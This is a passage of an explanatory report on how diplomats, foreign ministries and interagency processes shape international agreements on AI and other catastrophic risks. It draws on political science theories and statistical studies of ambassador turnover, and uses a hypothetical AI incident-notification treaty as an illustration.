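# How diplomatic services influence international agreements on AI and other catastrophic risks

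## What diplomatic services are and how a negotiating position is made

A diplomatic service is the permanent staff through which a state deals with other states. Its members work in the foreign ministry at home (in the United States, the State Department), in embassies abroad, and in missions to international organisations such as the United Nations. They negotiate treaties and lesser agreements, report on what other governments want, and look after their own country's interests and citizens. They have taken part in negotiations over nuclear, chemical and biological weapons for decades. Since 2023 governments have also been negotiating over artificial intelligence, at summits, at the United Nations and in talks between the United States and China.

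Most of these subjects involve catastrophic risk, which here means the possibility of an event that crosses borders and either kills people on a mass scale or wrecks systems that whole societies depend on. Nuclear war and an engineered epidemic are the standard cases. A newer one would be an AI system that helps someone build a nuclear or biological weapon, or that its developers can no longer control. Disputes over the internet and cyber security are mostly not catastrophic in this sense, but they are the closest precedent for talks about a technology that private companies build and run.

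### Ministries, embassies and missions

The *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961), which sets the basic rules of diplomacy, lists an embassy's functions as representing its state, protecting the interests of that state and its nationals, negotiating with the host government, lawfully gathering information about the host country and reporting it home, and promoting friendly relations. The convention also requires an embassy to conduct official business with or through the host's foreign ministry, unless the two states agree on another ministry. That exception is useful for AI because the officials who understand the subject often work outside the foreign ministry.

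A permanent mission does similar work at an international organisation, where it deals with all the member states at once. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Representation of States* (1975) lists negotiating "with and within" the organisation among a mission's functions. It also defines a delegate as any person a state designates to represent it at a conference, so a delegation can include engineers, military officers or trade officials as well as diplomats.

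A foreign ministry's headquarters has regional desks, which follow countries, and functional bureaus, which follow subjects. The State Department's *Organization* (2018) lists the Bureau of African Affairs as regional and the Bureau of Economic and Business Affairs as functional. An AI proposal would normally start in a functional bureau, whose staff know the subject, and would then need input from the regional desks, whose staff know what the French or Kenyan government would accept. The department's 2025 reorganisation gave more responsibility to the regional bureaus, according to *The U.S. Department of State* (2025), a briefing from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress.

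According to the same briefing, the State Department had around 80,000 employees in September 2024, but only about 14,000 belonged to the Foreign Service, the US diplomatic service. Some 51,000 were local staff, mostly citizens of the host countries. Only a small fraction of the 14,000 might shape an AI agreement.

Most diplomats are generalists who move every few years between countries and subjects, while specialists stay with one field, such as arms control or technology policy. Generalists have experience of bargaining and of foreign governments, but may have worked on AI for only a year. Specialists can tell whether a clause makes technical sense, but may never have had to persuade a hostile delegation to accept one.

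### Career diplomats and political appointees

Career diplomats join the service and rise within it. In the United States, an "up-or-out" rule requires them to earn promotion within a set period or leave, according to *Trust is Gone* (2026), a report by the diplomats' union, the American Foreign Service Association. The president or government chooses political appointees from outside the service.

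The US president picks ambassadors from two short lists, according to Malis (2023), *Status and Influence in the Foreign Policy Bureaucracy*. The Secretary of State provides a list of career diplomats, and White House staff provide a list of outsiders. The host government must accept the candidate and the Senate must confirm them. Ambassadors from either list have the same legal authority. When the post falls vacant, the deputy, always a career diplomat, usually takes over as chargé d'affaires, the acting chief of mission. Vacancies may affect how much attention a country gets in Washington. CBS News' *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says* (2026) reported that 93 of 196 ambassador posts were vacant in late October 2026.

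Malis reports that by custom about 70 percent of American ambassadors came from the career service and 30 percent from outside. But AFSA (2026) counted 75 ambassadorial appointments in President Trump's second term up to 11 March 2026, and only six went to career diplomats. *Is Washington dropping the diplomatic ball?* (2026), written by a former ambassador for The Jakarta Post, gives a lower political share, about 80 percent of the names sent to the Senate. AFSA's count is from seven months earlier and treats nominees from the ordinary civil service as political, which may explain part of the gap. The article also notes that the United States relies on political ambassadors more than comparable countries do, so findings about American appointees may not apply to, say, the British or Japanese service.

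### One proposal, from a desk to ratification

Suppose a few State Department officials want an international rule requiring governments to notify other states within 72 hours when an AI system on their territory causes, or nearly causes, serious harm abroad. The proposal is hypothetical, but the American procedure it would follow is unusually well documented because the department publishes its internal manual. Other governments go through similar stages under other names.

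A desk officer in a functional bureau writes the first draft. The draft might borrow from the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which states concluded in 1986 after the Chernobyl disaster. It has to specify what counts as an incident, whether near misses count, and who receives the notice. Career officials have more freedom over the wording at this stage than at any later one, but they have very little authority, and a superior can end the effort by not acting on the draft.

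If the superior likes it, the desk must ask permission to negotiate. *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), a chapter of the State Department's manual, requires written authority from the Secretary of State, or an officer the Secretary has empowered, before anyone negotiates a treaty or other significant agreement, or even holds exploratory talks with a foreign government. The desk makes the request in an action memorandum. Before the memorandum reaches the Secretary, the desk must clear it with the department's lawyers, its congressional office, the other bureaus concerned, and any other department with "a substantial interest in the subject matter".

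That last requirement brings in the interagency process, through which a government's departments settle a common position. Departments outside the foreign ministry that are responsible for a particular field, such as defence, trade or technology, are called line ministries. In the invented case, the Defense Department would probably want military systems left out. The Commerce Department might object that 72 hours is too short for the companies. Intelligence agencies might worry that a notice would reveal an unpatched weakness to a rival. If the rule obliged companies to report incidents to the government, it could require a significant new regulation, and the manual then requires consultation with the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews spending and regulation. Officials who cannot agree refer the dispute to more senior committees under the National Security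 Council, and finally to the president. Any of these departments can weaken the proposal, and a determined one can delay it for months without formally refusing.

The foreign ministry does not control this process alone. Other ministries also negotiate abroad. An internal order of the US Commerce Department sets rules for staff who do so, and they need the Secretary of State's prior authorisation for only some agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of the State Department* records a common view that the State Department, though formally in the lead, has struggled since the Second World War to stay ahead of other agencies. Joe Devanny makes a similar point about foreign ministries generally in *Foreign Ministries and Cyber Power*, a 2023 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank. He writes that they lost their monopoly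 on foreign contacts long ago but still lead in diplomatic forums and can keep other departments' dealings consistent.

Once the departments agree, the delegation receives instructions, which are written orders on what it may propose, accept and refuse. They might let the American delegates open with 72 hours, fall back to a week, and refuse any clause that covers military systems. The negotiators need new clearance before presenting any position beyond the instructions as American policy. This formally leaves them little room, but the desk that drafted the proposal often drafts the instructions too, so the negotiators may have written much of their own orders.

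The delegation also needs a forum to negotiate in. A UN body works under a mandate, a text that sets out what it may discuss or draft, and by when. States fight hard over mandates because a government that dislikes incident notification can agree to a mandate only to "exchange views" on it for two years, which rules out a treaty before anyone has proposed a clause. The people who draft the mandate may therefore influence the result more than the delegates who later work under it.

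Once bargaining starts, delegates put disputed words in square brackets and trade concessions on them. Suppose another state offers to accept notification, but only for incidents in which people die. Under the State Department's *Guidelines for Concluding International Agreements* (2025), American negotiators are supposed to send any such counterproposal to Washington and wait. Officials there may revise the instructions, after consulting Defense and Commerce again, or tell the delegation to hold firm. Meanwhile, the chair of the talks, usually a diplomat from a participating state, can propose a compromise text that everyone else then has to work from.

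The delegation's report home matters a good deal. It gives the delegation's judgement of whether the other side is bluffing, what that side would accept in return, and which third states might help, and officials in the capital may have few other ways to check these judgements. An ambassador who thinks the deal is worth having can write the report differently from one who doesn't, without misstating the facts. Political pressure can also distort it. Some respondents to AFSA's 2026 survey said that reports from the field had to reflect Washington's political views. A State Department adviser dismissed the survey as the work of disgruntled employees. It was voluntary, and 1,061 of the 6,400 members who received it replied, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

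When the delegates have a text, they have to adopt it, and procedure can determine whether they succeed. Under the consensus rule, a body adopts a decision only if no participating state objects, but nobody needs to speak in favour. In the UN General Assembly, the presiding officer notes that there is no objection, according to the Guide to Humanitarian Law's *General Assembly*. A single state can break consensus there by asking for a vote, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, but the majority can still win that vote. In a body that may act only by consensus, such as the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, one objection stops the decision. Sponsors of the incident rule would therefore care a great deal about which body they took it to.

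Timing also matters a little. The United Nations' *Action Phase*, a guide to General Assembly procedure, explains that a draft resolution must normally circulate the day before the Assembly considers it, which gives governments a night to check for wording they cannot accept.

Adopting the text does not bind the United States. The negotiators need a written instruction to sign it, separate from their authority to negotiate, even if they already hold "full powers", the formal document naming them as signatories. If the text is a treaty, two-thirds of the senators present must then consent before the president can ratify it, which formally commits the country. Just over a third of them can therefore block a treaty that every department and every foreign government has accepted. The president can avoid that vote by concluding another kind of agreement, if an existing treaty, legislation or the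 president's own constitutional powers provide a basis for it.

States can also make an agreement without legal obligations. A legally binding instrument, such as a treaty or protocol, creates duties in international law. Most General Assembly resolutions do not, and neither does a declaration in which governments say they "intend to" notify each other of AI incidents. Governments can finish non-binding texts quickly and abandon them just as easily. Some of these texts still matter to the US Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* describes a 2022 amendment that requires the Secretary of State to send Congress certain non-binding texts as well as binding agreements.

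### Routes around the delegation

Leaders do not have to follow the usual process. Before a summit, each leader appoints a sherpa, a personal representative who prepares the meeting and its text. Sherpas often work from the leader's office, though many have been diplomats. They could draft two or three sentences on AI incidents for a summit communiqué while the delegation in Geneva was still arguing over disputed wording.

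A back channel is a confidential line between leaders, or their closest aides, that bypasses the official delegations. It lets them make concessions that neither side could safely make in public, and it keeps out departments that would object. But the people with the technical knowledge may not see the bargain until the leaders have struck it, and a delegation may go on defending a point that its own leader has already conceded.

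Some preparatory work goes to a group of governmental experts, whose state-appointed members draft findings or rules under a UN mandate. Many of these members are diplomats rather than scientists, and they take instructions from their capitals. If such a group agreed on a definition of an AI incident, later negotiators might well start from it, which would give the group's members some influence over a treaty they didn't negotiate.

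### Whether diplomats alter outcomes

These steps can be read as a way to control diplomats, since others authorise the talks, clear the wording, approve the signature and ratify the agreement. Malis quotes the phrase "human fax machine" for an envoy who accepts that role, and the retort of a former ambassador, Ellis Briggs, that anyone content to pass messages should not hold the job. Yet the same steps give diplomats many chances to choose the words or judge what the other side will accept. This raises the question of whether diplomats change outcomes or only convey what others have decided.

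Diplomatic services alter an outcome if, with the same leaders, interests and balance of power, a different diplomat or a weaker service would have produced a different result. The result might differ in whether states reach an agreement, what it says, who joins, or how long it takes. A negotiator who writes a clause that the president would have insisted on anyway has not altered the outcome. But negotiators may save a treaty by persuading their own government to drop a hopeless demand, and this influence would not be visible in the treaty's text.

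No single kind of evidence settles this. Theories of bargaining and bureaucracy identify where diplomats could have influence. Statistical studies compare outcomes when an embassy has an ambassador and when it does not, across many countries and years, but they measure things like presidential visits and signed agreements more easily than the quality of a clause. Fieldwork, interviews and internal documents reveal more about the drafting, though participants tend to remember their own part as important. Audits count staff and skills, which a ministry may not use. Archives let historians follow a proposal from memo to treaty, mostly for talks that ended decades ago. The AI negotiations of 2023 to 2026 provide the most direct evidence but are the least documented, because most of the instructions and reports remain secret.

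## Theories of how much diplomats can influence agreements

Scholars of international relations disagree about whether diplomats' choices make much difference to agreements. Depending on the theory, an agreement mainly reflects the balance of power, the diplomats who negotiate it, the contest between government departments, the people who must ratify it, or the experts who define the problem. Few scholars hold only one of these views, but the theories imply different outcomes when an ambassador's post is empty, a leader bypasses the foreign ministry, or a ministry loses its specialists.

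### Power and interests

The most sceptical account is that a state's power and interests determine what it will sign, and diplomats only communicate the decision. On this view, no diplomat could persuade China's leaders to sign an AI treaty they thought would lock in an American lead, but almost any competent diplomat could secure a deal if the Chinese and American governments feared the same accident. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) quotes an extreme version from a conference paper by the political scientist David Lake, who wrote that the state takes its interests from the international system "at all times and under all circumstances".

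The sceptics have a good argument that diplomacy could accompany cooperation without causing any of it. Governments tend to negotiate when talks look promising or when a threat leaves them little choice, and they open embassies where they see opportunities for trade and close them when relations sour. *Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy* (Malis, 2021) sets out this argument before disputing the sceptics' conclusion. Modern communications strengthen the sceptics' case, and *A Review of 'Delegated Diplomacy'* (Spokojny, 2023) asks why leaders who can speak to each other instantly would bother with diplomats at all.

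Putnam objects that governments seldom agree internally on what the national interest is. He cites a study of international crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found that top decision-makers disagreed with each other in half of the crises they studied. If the State and Defense Departments disagree about whether inspections serve American interests, we can't predict from the balance of power which department will win.

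A sceptic can reply that the leader settles such disputes and everyone else then follows that decision. Diplomats would still have a minor role, but the sceptic would have to give up the claim that the international system fixes a state's interests. The sceptical account is also much more convincing about whether states sign an agreement than about its terms. It is hard to see how the balance of power could determine whether governments have 72 hours or a week to report an AI incident.

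### Diplomats as agents

In economics, an agent is someone who acts on another person's behalf. Agents often want something slightly different from what that person wants, and they usually know more about the job. Malis argues that ambassadors fit this description. An ambassador normally cares more about good relations with the host country than anyone else in the government, and will devote more time, favours and political capital to them. Ambassadors make some decisions themselves and can lobby Washington on others. Leaders can't supervise all of this because there is too much of it.

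One of Malis's examples is John Wolf, who became US ambassador to Malaysia in 1992 and found the embassy "basically on idle". Wolf stopped pressing a quarrel over a proposed East Asian economic group, which had infuriated the Secretary of State. He then arranged meetings to promote the American F-18 fighter and coached its manufacturer on the bid. Within a year, Malaysia agreed to buy $750 million worth of American aircraft. Officials in Washington could have run the same campaign, but they had other priorities. Much of the story comes from Wolf's recollections, so it may overstate his part.

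Lindsey (2023) argues in *Delegated Diplomacy* that it could be a mistake for leaders to appoint only diplomats who agree with them about everything. He thinks the main difficulty in diplomacy is getting the other side to believe a message, rather than delivering it.

Lindsey's ideal diplomat has preferences somewhere between those of his own country and those of the host country. Suppose the American president warns a foreign government that he will abandon a treaty unless it admits inspectors. He would have a reason to say this even if he were bluffing. An ambassador who wants exactly what the president wants would repeat the bluff, so the host government learns nothing from him. But an ambassador who is known to care about the host country would be reluctant to frighten it into a needless concession, so the host has some reason to believe him when he says the threat is real. If he fully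 shared the host's aims, however, he might reveal what Washington would settle for.

Robert Trager, another political scientist, gives a different reason to take private threats seriously. A threat can damage relations and prompt the other side to arm or look for allies, so a government has some reason not to make one lightly.

Lindsey illustrates his theory with two American ambassadors from the First World War. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*, he says Walter Hines Page, who sympathised with Britain, helped to manage relations at critical moments. James Gerard did not sympathise with Germany, and the German government treated him as a messenger. The comparison gives the theory some support, but German submarines were sinking ships with Americans on board, so a friendlier ambassador might not have helped much.

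A leader may also benefit from appointing a negotiator tougher than themselves, since someone who visibly cannot make concessions may win more from the other side. But Malis (2024) points out in *Foreign Policy Appointments* that a leader can overrule or dismiss most appointees, so a foreign government needs some reason to think the tough appointee will affect policy.

Malis uses a mathematical model of a crisis to identify two possible reasons why a leader's choice of minister matters. A hawkish minister's advice can deter an adversary, but only if the leader would follow it when the crisis came. If the minister is independent enough to criticise a bad decision in public, the leader may act differently to avoid that criticism. Either appointment can also push policy away from what voters want or make it harder for them to judge their leader.

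Leaders in Malis's model never choose advisers with a dovish bias, while Lindsey expects them to choose sympathetic ambassadors. The predictions differ because Malis's minister advises the leader at home and Lindsey's ambassador has to convince foreigners. The same president could therefore sensibly appoint a minister without a dovish bias and a sympathetic ambassador.

The obvious objection to the whole agent account is that leaders can dismiss ambassadors at any time, which would seem to leave ambassadors little room for independence. But leaders can only punish what they notice, and dismissing an ambassador whom the host country trusts also loses that trust. H-Diplo (2023), an online forum for historians of diplomacy, quotes Lindsey's own answer that there is little point in sending someone "entirely tethered to the positions of the sending country".

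### Competition between departments

Diplomats also compete with other officials in their own government for influence over policy. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision*, a 1971 book on the Cuban Missile Crisis, presented foreign policy as the product of bargaining between officials of different ranks and departments. This bargaining may produce a policy that none of them would have chosen alone.

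What officials want depends partly on their jobs. This idea is known as Miles's law, after the American administrator Rufus Miles, who said "where you stand depends on where you sit". If the subject is inspections, a defence official asks what the inspectors might see, a commerce official asks what companies will have to pay, and a diplomat asks how the other government will react. Each may sincerely believe they are defending the national interest. In a book on the US foreign policy bureaucracy, quoted by Malis, Morton Halperin and Priscilla Clapp observe that diplomats abroad often see better relations with their hosts as vital to American security and think Washington's priorities are out of touch.

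Malis describes a dispute in which both officials took the position that Miles's law would predict. In October 2000, al-Qaeda bombed the USS Cole, an American destroyer, in the Yemeni port of Aden. Marines and FBI agents arrived in force. Ambassador Barbara Bodine wanted smaller teams with smaller weapons because she worried about relations with Yemen. John O'Neill, the chief FBI investigator, replied that he had come to investigate a crime, not to conduct diplomacy. Bodine eventually used her authority as chief of mission to block him from entering the country.

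Government departments tend to care most about different clauses of a treaty. During the Law of the Sea talks, Putnam notes, the US Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining rights. If each department dictates the terms on its own subject, the combined position will probably be unacceptable to other countries. It will also be hard to change, since the departments may have spent months agreeing on it. Diplomats could therefore influence an agreement more by persuading departments to leave some room for concessions than by arguing brilliantly at the conference.

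Critics of Allison replied that he had underestimated the president, who appoints the top officials and can dismiss them. This criticism is fair when the president is paying attention, but presidents have time for only a few issues, and lower-ranking officials settle most of the rest. I expect Allison's account to explain how an agreement defines an AI incident much better than it explains a decision to sign a treaty with China.

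Miles's law may also be too simple. Haas (1992), in the introduction to a journal issue on expert networks, notes that training and personal views shape professionals' positions too. Moving an engineer from the Commerce Department to the State Department might therefore change her opinions less than Miles would expect.

### Bargaining abroad and at home

Putnam's own theory connects these domestic arguments to the international talks. He describes negotiation as a game on two levels. At the first, negotiators from different countries look for a tentative agreement. At the second, people in each country decide whether to accept it. Putnam calls this second step ratification, which for him covers much more than a vote in parliament. His ratifiers include a trade union that could wreck an agreement by refusing to cooperate, and the Japanese armed forces when Japan considered the London Naval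 Treaty in 1930.

A country's "win-set" is the set of all agreements that its ratifiers would accept. Two countries can reach an agreement only if their win-sets overlap. A negotiator who ignores their own country's win-set may sign a deal in good faith and then fail to get it ratified, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. Other governments that fear this may be reluctant to make concessions, however much they trust the negotiator.

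Putnam developed the theory from the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, Japan promised to try to grow faster, and the United States promised to lift price controls on domestic oil. In each country, a powerful minority inside the government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but could not get it adopted alone. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt publicly resisted a stimulus that he privately favoured. American negotiators occasionally asked their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil imports. Putnam thinks the policies would very probably not have happened without the summit, at least not on that scale or schedule, though he admits this is hard to prove.

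Disagreement at home can help a negotiator by increasing the number of treaties the country could ratify. Suppose a strict draft and a lenient draft of a treaty each face a yes-or-no vote. If 45 percent of ratifiers would accept only the strict draft, 45 percent only the lenient one, and 10 percent either, both drafts would pass with 55 percent of the vote. If instead 90 percent would accept only the strict draft and 10 percent either, the lenient draft would fail with just 10 percent. Putnam warns that a government that gives its negotiators tight instructions may rule out a text its own ratifiers would have passed.

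### A worked example

Suppose two states, X and Y, are negotiating over how much access foreign inspectors should have to their largest AI data centres. A score of 0 means no inspections and 10 means unannounced access to everything. X worries about cheating, and its ratifiers will accept any score of at least 5. Y worries about espionage, and its ratifiers will accept any score up to 7. The two states can agree on anything from 5 to 7. If they split the difference, they will settle on 6.

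More generally, if X's minimum is *x* and Y's maximum is *y*, agreement is possible only when *x* ≤ *y*, and the midpoint is (*x* + *y*)/2. Suppose X now requires a two-thirds vote instead of a simple majority, and the extra votes have to come from legislators who want tougher inspections. X's minimum rises to 6, and the midpoint moves to 6.5. X gets a better deal because its negotiator has less freedom. But if X's minimum rises to 8, it exceeds Y's maximum of 7, and no agreement is possible.

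A diplomat could change the result in several ways without changing either state's power.

**Finding the overlap.** In the original example, X will accept no less than 5 and Y will agree to no more than 7. Neither government announces its limit, and in public X demands 9 while Y offers 2. A diplomat from X who knows Y's officials well works out that they would accept 7, and proposes 6. A less experienced colleague assumes that 2 is Y's real limit and reports that the talks are hopeless. Only the first diplomat gets a treaty, even though the governments' interests are the same in both cases.

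**Widening a range.** Now suppose Y's ratifiers will accept no more than 4, which is below X's minimum of 5. X's diplomats discover that the resistance comes mainly from Y's chip companies, which fear that inspectors will steal their designs. X offers to exclude inspectors who have worked for a competitor. The companies drop their opposition, Y's maximum rises to 6, and a deal between 5 and 6 becomes possible. X's diplomats could also have closed the gap by persuading their own ministries to accept 4.

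Putnam thinks ambassadors often court opinion leaders and opposition parties to build domestic support for an agreement. In 1977 a negotiator for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) consulted Italian unions and left-wing parties, and the Fund then revised its proposal to emphasise long-term investment. The Communists' initial support for the new version later collapsed.

**Misreporting a range.** Suppose the limits are the original ones again, but X's negotiator claims that his legislature would reject anything below 7. If Y's negotiator believes him, the two settle on 7 instead of 6. But Y's negotiator might also exaggerate and claim a maximum of 6. The stated ranges would then not overlap, and the talks could fail even though both countries would have ratified anything from 5 to 7.

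Diplomats can also mislead their own side. An ambassador who badly wants a treaty might tell X's president that Y will never go above 5. The president then settles for 5, although Y would have accepted 7. If the ambassador instead reports a limit of 9, the president may hold out for 9 and get no treaty.

The negotiator's own preferences can also prevent an agreement. If X's chief negotiator refuses to sign anything below 8, there is no treaty, whatever the ratifiers think. Putnam gives the example of Woodrow Wilson, who refused to accept reservations to the Versailles Treaty. Most of the Senate would probably have accepted the treaty with those reservations, and Britain and France could have tolerated them.

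Wilson was a president, though, and the theory is harder to apply to diplomats because Putnam's chief negotiator is usually a political leader whom diplomats assist. Putnam also reports that the negotiators at Bonn usually misjudged politics in the other countries. If nobody can estimate a foreign win-set, finding the overlap is mostly luck. Arguably, a good embassy should reduce this ignorance, but Putnam doesn't show that embassies do.

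Explanations based on win-sets can also be circular, because a researcher can explain any failed negotiation afterwards by saying that the win-sets didn't overlap. As a better test, Putnam suggests checking whether negotiators aim their concessions at the foreign ratifiers whose votes are in doubt.

### Expertise and routine

In the worked example, both states already agree that the issue to bargain over is how strict inspections should be. Haas examines how governments come to see a problem in such terms. He argues that leaders may not know their own interests on technical subjects, especially after a crisis, so they turn to specialists.

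Some of these specialists form what Haas calls an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise and a claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim. Haas says that, unlike lobbyists, they would withdraw from the policy debate if their beliefs about causes proved wrong. He mentions atmospheric scientists employed by industry who stood by their findings about the ozone layer even though these were bad for their company.

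Such a network influences an agreement mostly before the bargaining starts. Its members explain what causes the danger and which remedies won't work, and leaders choose from the remaining options. If specialists convince governments that the computing power used to train an AI system is a good measure of its danger, diplomats will argue about where to set the threshold and may never discuss a treaty based on what the system can do. Members of the network can also take jobs in ministries and international secretariats, where their ideas may outlast the original crisis. Adler (1992) applied the concept to the arms-control specialists whose ideas preceded the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

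Generalist diplomats will mostly depend on other people's expertise, though a long-serving arms-control negotiator might well belong to the network. Foreign ministries can also resist technical ministries that move into their territory, and Haas cites early research in which many did.

Vincent Pouliot and other scholars of diplomatic practice focus more on diplomats' own expertise, which consists largely of routine skills, such as knowing who should circulate a draft, when to speak, and what wording other delegations will consider normal. Diplomats learn these skills on the job and may find them hard to write down. A proposal from someone who lacks them can fail even if it is technically sound.

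The power of experts is easy to exaggerate, since politicians can pick the ones who tell them what they want to hear. Haas accepts this, and also that the international distribution of power strongly limits what experts can achieve. In the same journal issue, John Ikenberry studied the economists who helped plan the economic order after the Second World War. He found that experts could agree only in areas away from the main political fights, which hardly describes AI in relations between the United States and China.

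Better knowledge doesn't always help cooperation. Haas describes talks on international commodity trade that collapsed after new research suggested that cooperation would not benefit everyone. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most research on the theory looks at groups of scientists and single cases, which makes it hard to tell how often governments ignore their experts.

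Haas's best reply is that when politicians consult experts only for political cover, the experts may still move the policy towards their own aims. This seems plausible for the details of an agreement, which politicians have less time for and fewer fixed opinions about.

### What each account predicts

The predictions in the table are partly inferences, since the original works do not cover all of these situations. Malis addresses vacancies most explicitly. He expects a vacancy to harm relations because an acting chief of mission has less influence at home and so makes less credible commitments. He has tested this on American ambassadors.

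| Account | A post is vacant | A leader bypasses the ministry | Expertise is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and interests | Little changes, because the stand-in delivers the same messages | The states reach much the same deal, perhaps faster | The text may be clumsier, but the same states gain |
| Diplomats as agents | Cooperation falls and disputes become more likely | The other side finds threats and assurances harder to believe | The damage is greatest when trusted individuals leave |
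| Competing departments | Policy shifts towards the departments still at the table | The deal comes quickly, but excluded departments obstruct it later | The ministry loses more arguments to its rivals |
| Two-level bargaining | Governments miss possible deals, mainly where the overlap is small | A leader can offer more, but may misjudge what ratifiers will accept | Negotiators misread foreign limits and overlook useful trades |
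| Expertise and routine | Little changes if the specialists remain in place | The text is vague, or follows whichever experts the leader's aides consulted | Fewer workable proposals reach the negotiators |

Some results would fit several theories. If cooperation falls when an ambassador leaves, that counts against the purely sceptical view, but the cause could be lost trust, less influence in Washington or poorer information about the host country. To tell the theories apart, researchers would need to look at what changed. A shift towards the Defense Department's position would suggest competition between departments, and a rejected treaty would suggest that someone misjudged what the ratifiers would accept.

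It is also hard to tell whether a successful back channel helped produce an agreement, because leaders may be more likely to use one when they already want a deal. The loss of expertise could take the longest to detect, because a ministry that dismisses its specialists can keep using their definitions and draft clauses for years. It may not notice the loss until it has to negotiate about something new.

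## Statistical studies of ambassadors, vacancies and appointments

Measuring what diplomats achieve is hard mainly because, as sceptics point out, diplomacy can accompany cooperation without causing it. If countries with experienced American ambassadors sign more agreements with the United States, the State Department may have sent its best people to countries that were ready to sign anyway. The bias can also make ambassadors look harmful. A president might rush an ambassador to a country close to a crisis, and a researcher who counted crises afterwards could wrongly conclude that ambassadors cause them.

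Comparing embassies with and without an ambassador can be misleading. Many posts are empty only because the last ambassador's term ended, but presidents also recall ambassadors in protest, usually when relations are already bad. Malis compares years in which an American ambassador's post changed hands or stood empty with years in which the same ambassador served throughout. Across all countries, a new military dispute with the United States began in 3.3 percent of the turnover years and 1.0 percent of the others. When he excludes countries without normal diplomatic relations, the figure for turnover years falls to 1.9 percent. More than half of the original gap therefore came from countries where the ambassador was probably missing because relations were already bad.

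### The three-year rotation

Malis's 2021 study avoids much of this problem by using the State Department's usual practice of moving ambassadors after about three years. An ambassador who arrived in 2001 would probably leave in 2004, and whoever arranged the 2001 arrival is unlikely to have been thinking about a trade deal or a quarrel three years later. The arrival date is what economists call an instrumental variable, meaning that it affects the suspected cause, here turnover, and should have no other connection with the outcome.

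A hypothetical example with 200 countries shows how the method works. In 100 of them, the American ambassador arrived three years ago, so a change is due this year. No change is due in the other 100. The ambassador changes this year in 65 countries in the first group and in 40 in the second, because some ambassadors resign, fall ill or fall out with the president. American exports average $975 million to countries in the first group and $1,000 million to those in the second.

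The due countries have 25 extra turnovers, and together they buy $2.5 billion less from the United States. If the schedule affects exports only through turnovers, those 25 turnovers must explain the whole shortfall, so each one cost $100 million, or 10 percent of a country's purchases. As a formula:

effect of a turnover = difference in average exports ÷ difference in the share of posts that change hands = −$25 million ÷ 0.25 = −$100 million

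The calculation compares countries by their place in the schedule, not by whether they had a turnover. Political recalls therefore don't bias the estimate, provided they are equally common in the groups being compared.

The real figures are close to the invented ones. Malis compares each country with itself over time from 1960 to 2014, adjusting for factors such as the size of its economy, its political system and its earlier disputes. An ambassador's arrival raised the chance of a turnover three years later by about 25 percentage points, and exports in that third year were 2.6 percent lower. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an export loss of about 10 percent for each turnover.

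Malis's other outcome is the start of a militarised dispute, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force short of war against another. The table gives both the estimate based on the schedule and one from an ordinary regression, which compares turnover years directly with other years. The ranges are calculated from the standard errors he reports.

| Effect of a turnover on | Country-years | Ordinary regression | Estimate from the schedule | 95 percent range |
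|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a new militarised dispute | 6,279 | +0.9 points | +2.2 points | just above 0 to +4.4 points |
| US exports of goods | 6,768 | −2.3 percent | −10 percent | −2 to −17 percent |

Both results are statistically significant by the usual test, but the one on disputes only narrowly, and new disputes began in just 86 country-years in the sample. The direction of the effect on disputes is more believable than its size. The 2.2 points can't apply to every turnover, because new disputes began in only 1.9 percent of turnover years. Either the scheduled turnovers are unusually risky or the estimate is too high, which its wide range easily allows.

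Malis offers two explanations for why the more careful method produces larger effects. Presidents may avoid leaving a post empty when a vacancy would do the most damage, which would make ordinary comparisons understate the harm. Or the countries that keep to the schedule may be more sensitive to the loss of an ambassador. The schedule-based estimate describes only these countries, which tend to be minor. Their average score on an index of national capabilities is 0.001, compared with 0.006 for the whole sample, and the American president visited them about half as often.

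The method would fail if an ambassador's arrival affected exports three years later through something other than the scheduled departure. For example, an arrival usually follows a vacancy, and contracts lost during that vacancy might still be missing three years later. In that case, exports should already be low in the second year. Malis checked the years before and after the scheduled departure and found no effect on exports or disputes in either year. This is strong evidence that he is measuring the effect of the departure, since it is hard to think of anything else that would harm relations three years after an arrival but not two or four.

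Some of his cases show how a vacant ambassadorship might lead to a dispute. The United States and Canada had four militarised disputes between 1979 and 1997, all over fishing. In 1994, when Canada threatened to obstruct American boats on their way to Alaska, Ambassador James Blanchard persuaded the White House to cap the American salmon catch, and talks continued. Blanchard left in spring 1996, and the post stayed vacant into 1997. In May 1997, the Canadian coast guard began armed seizures of American fishing boats.

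Three of the four Canadian disputes coincided with a turnover. This is limited evidence, because about 43 percent of country-years in the sample included a turnover, and at that rate at least three of four disputes would coincide with one by chance about a fifth of the time. The account of 1994 also comes largely from Blanchard's memoir. In a long oral history, the acting chief who followed him mentioned no efforts of his own on fisheries, which fits Malis's argument but does not prove it.

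The case of Egypt in 1964 bears more directly on how agreements are made. American food aid supplied over half of Egypt's wheat, under a deal that was about to expire. The US ambassador left in June, and by August nobody had begun talks on renewal. Egypt's ambassador in Washington complained that the Americans had done no real business with his country for months. The new US ambassador, Lucius Battle, reached Cairo in late September with no experience of the region. By November he was urging Washington to renew the deal. In December the Egyptian air force shot down an American oil company's plane, killing both pilots, and President Nasser denounced American pressure in a speech.

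Nasser had other reasons to lash out, since his economy was in trouble and Khrushchev, his patron in Moscow, had just lost power. But Battle did affect the terms of later aid. He proposed a series of short-term agreements to keep the two governments negotiating almost all the time, and President Johnson accepted the idea.

### Acting chiefs of mission

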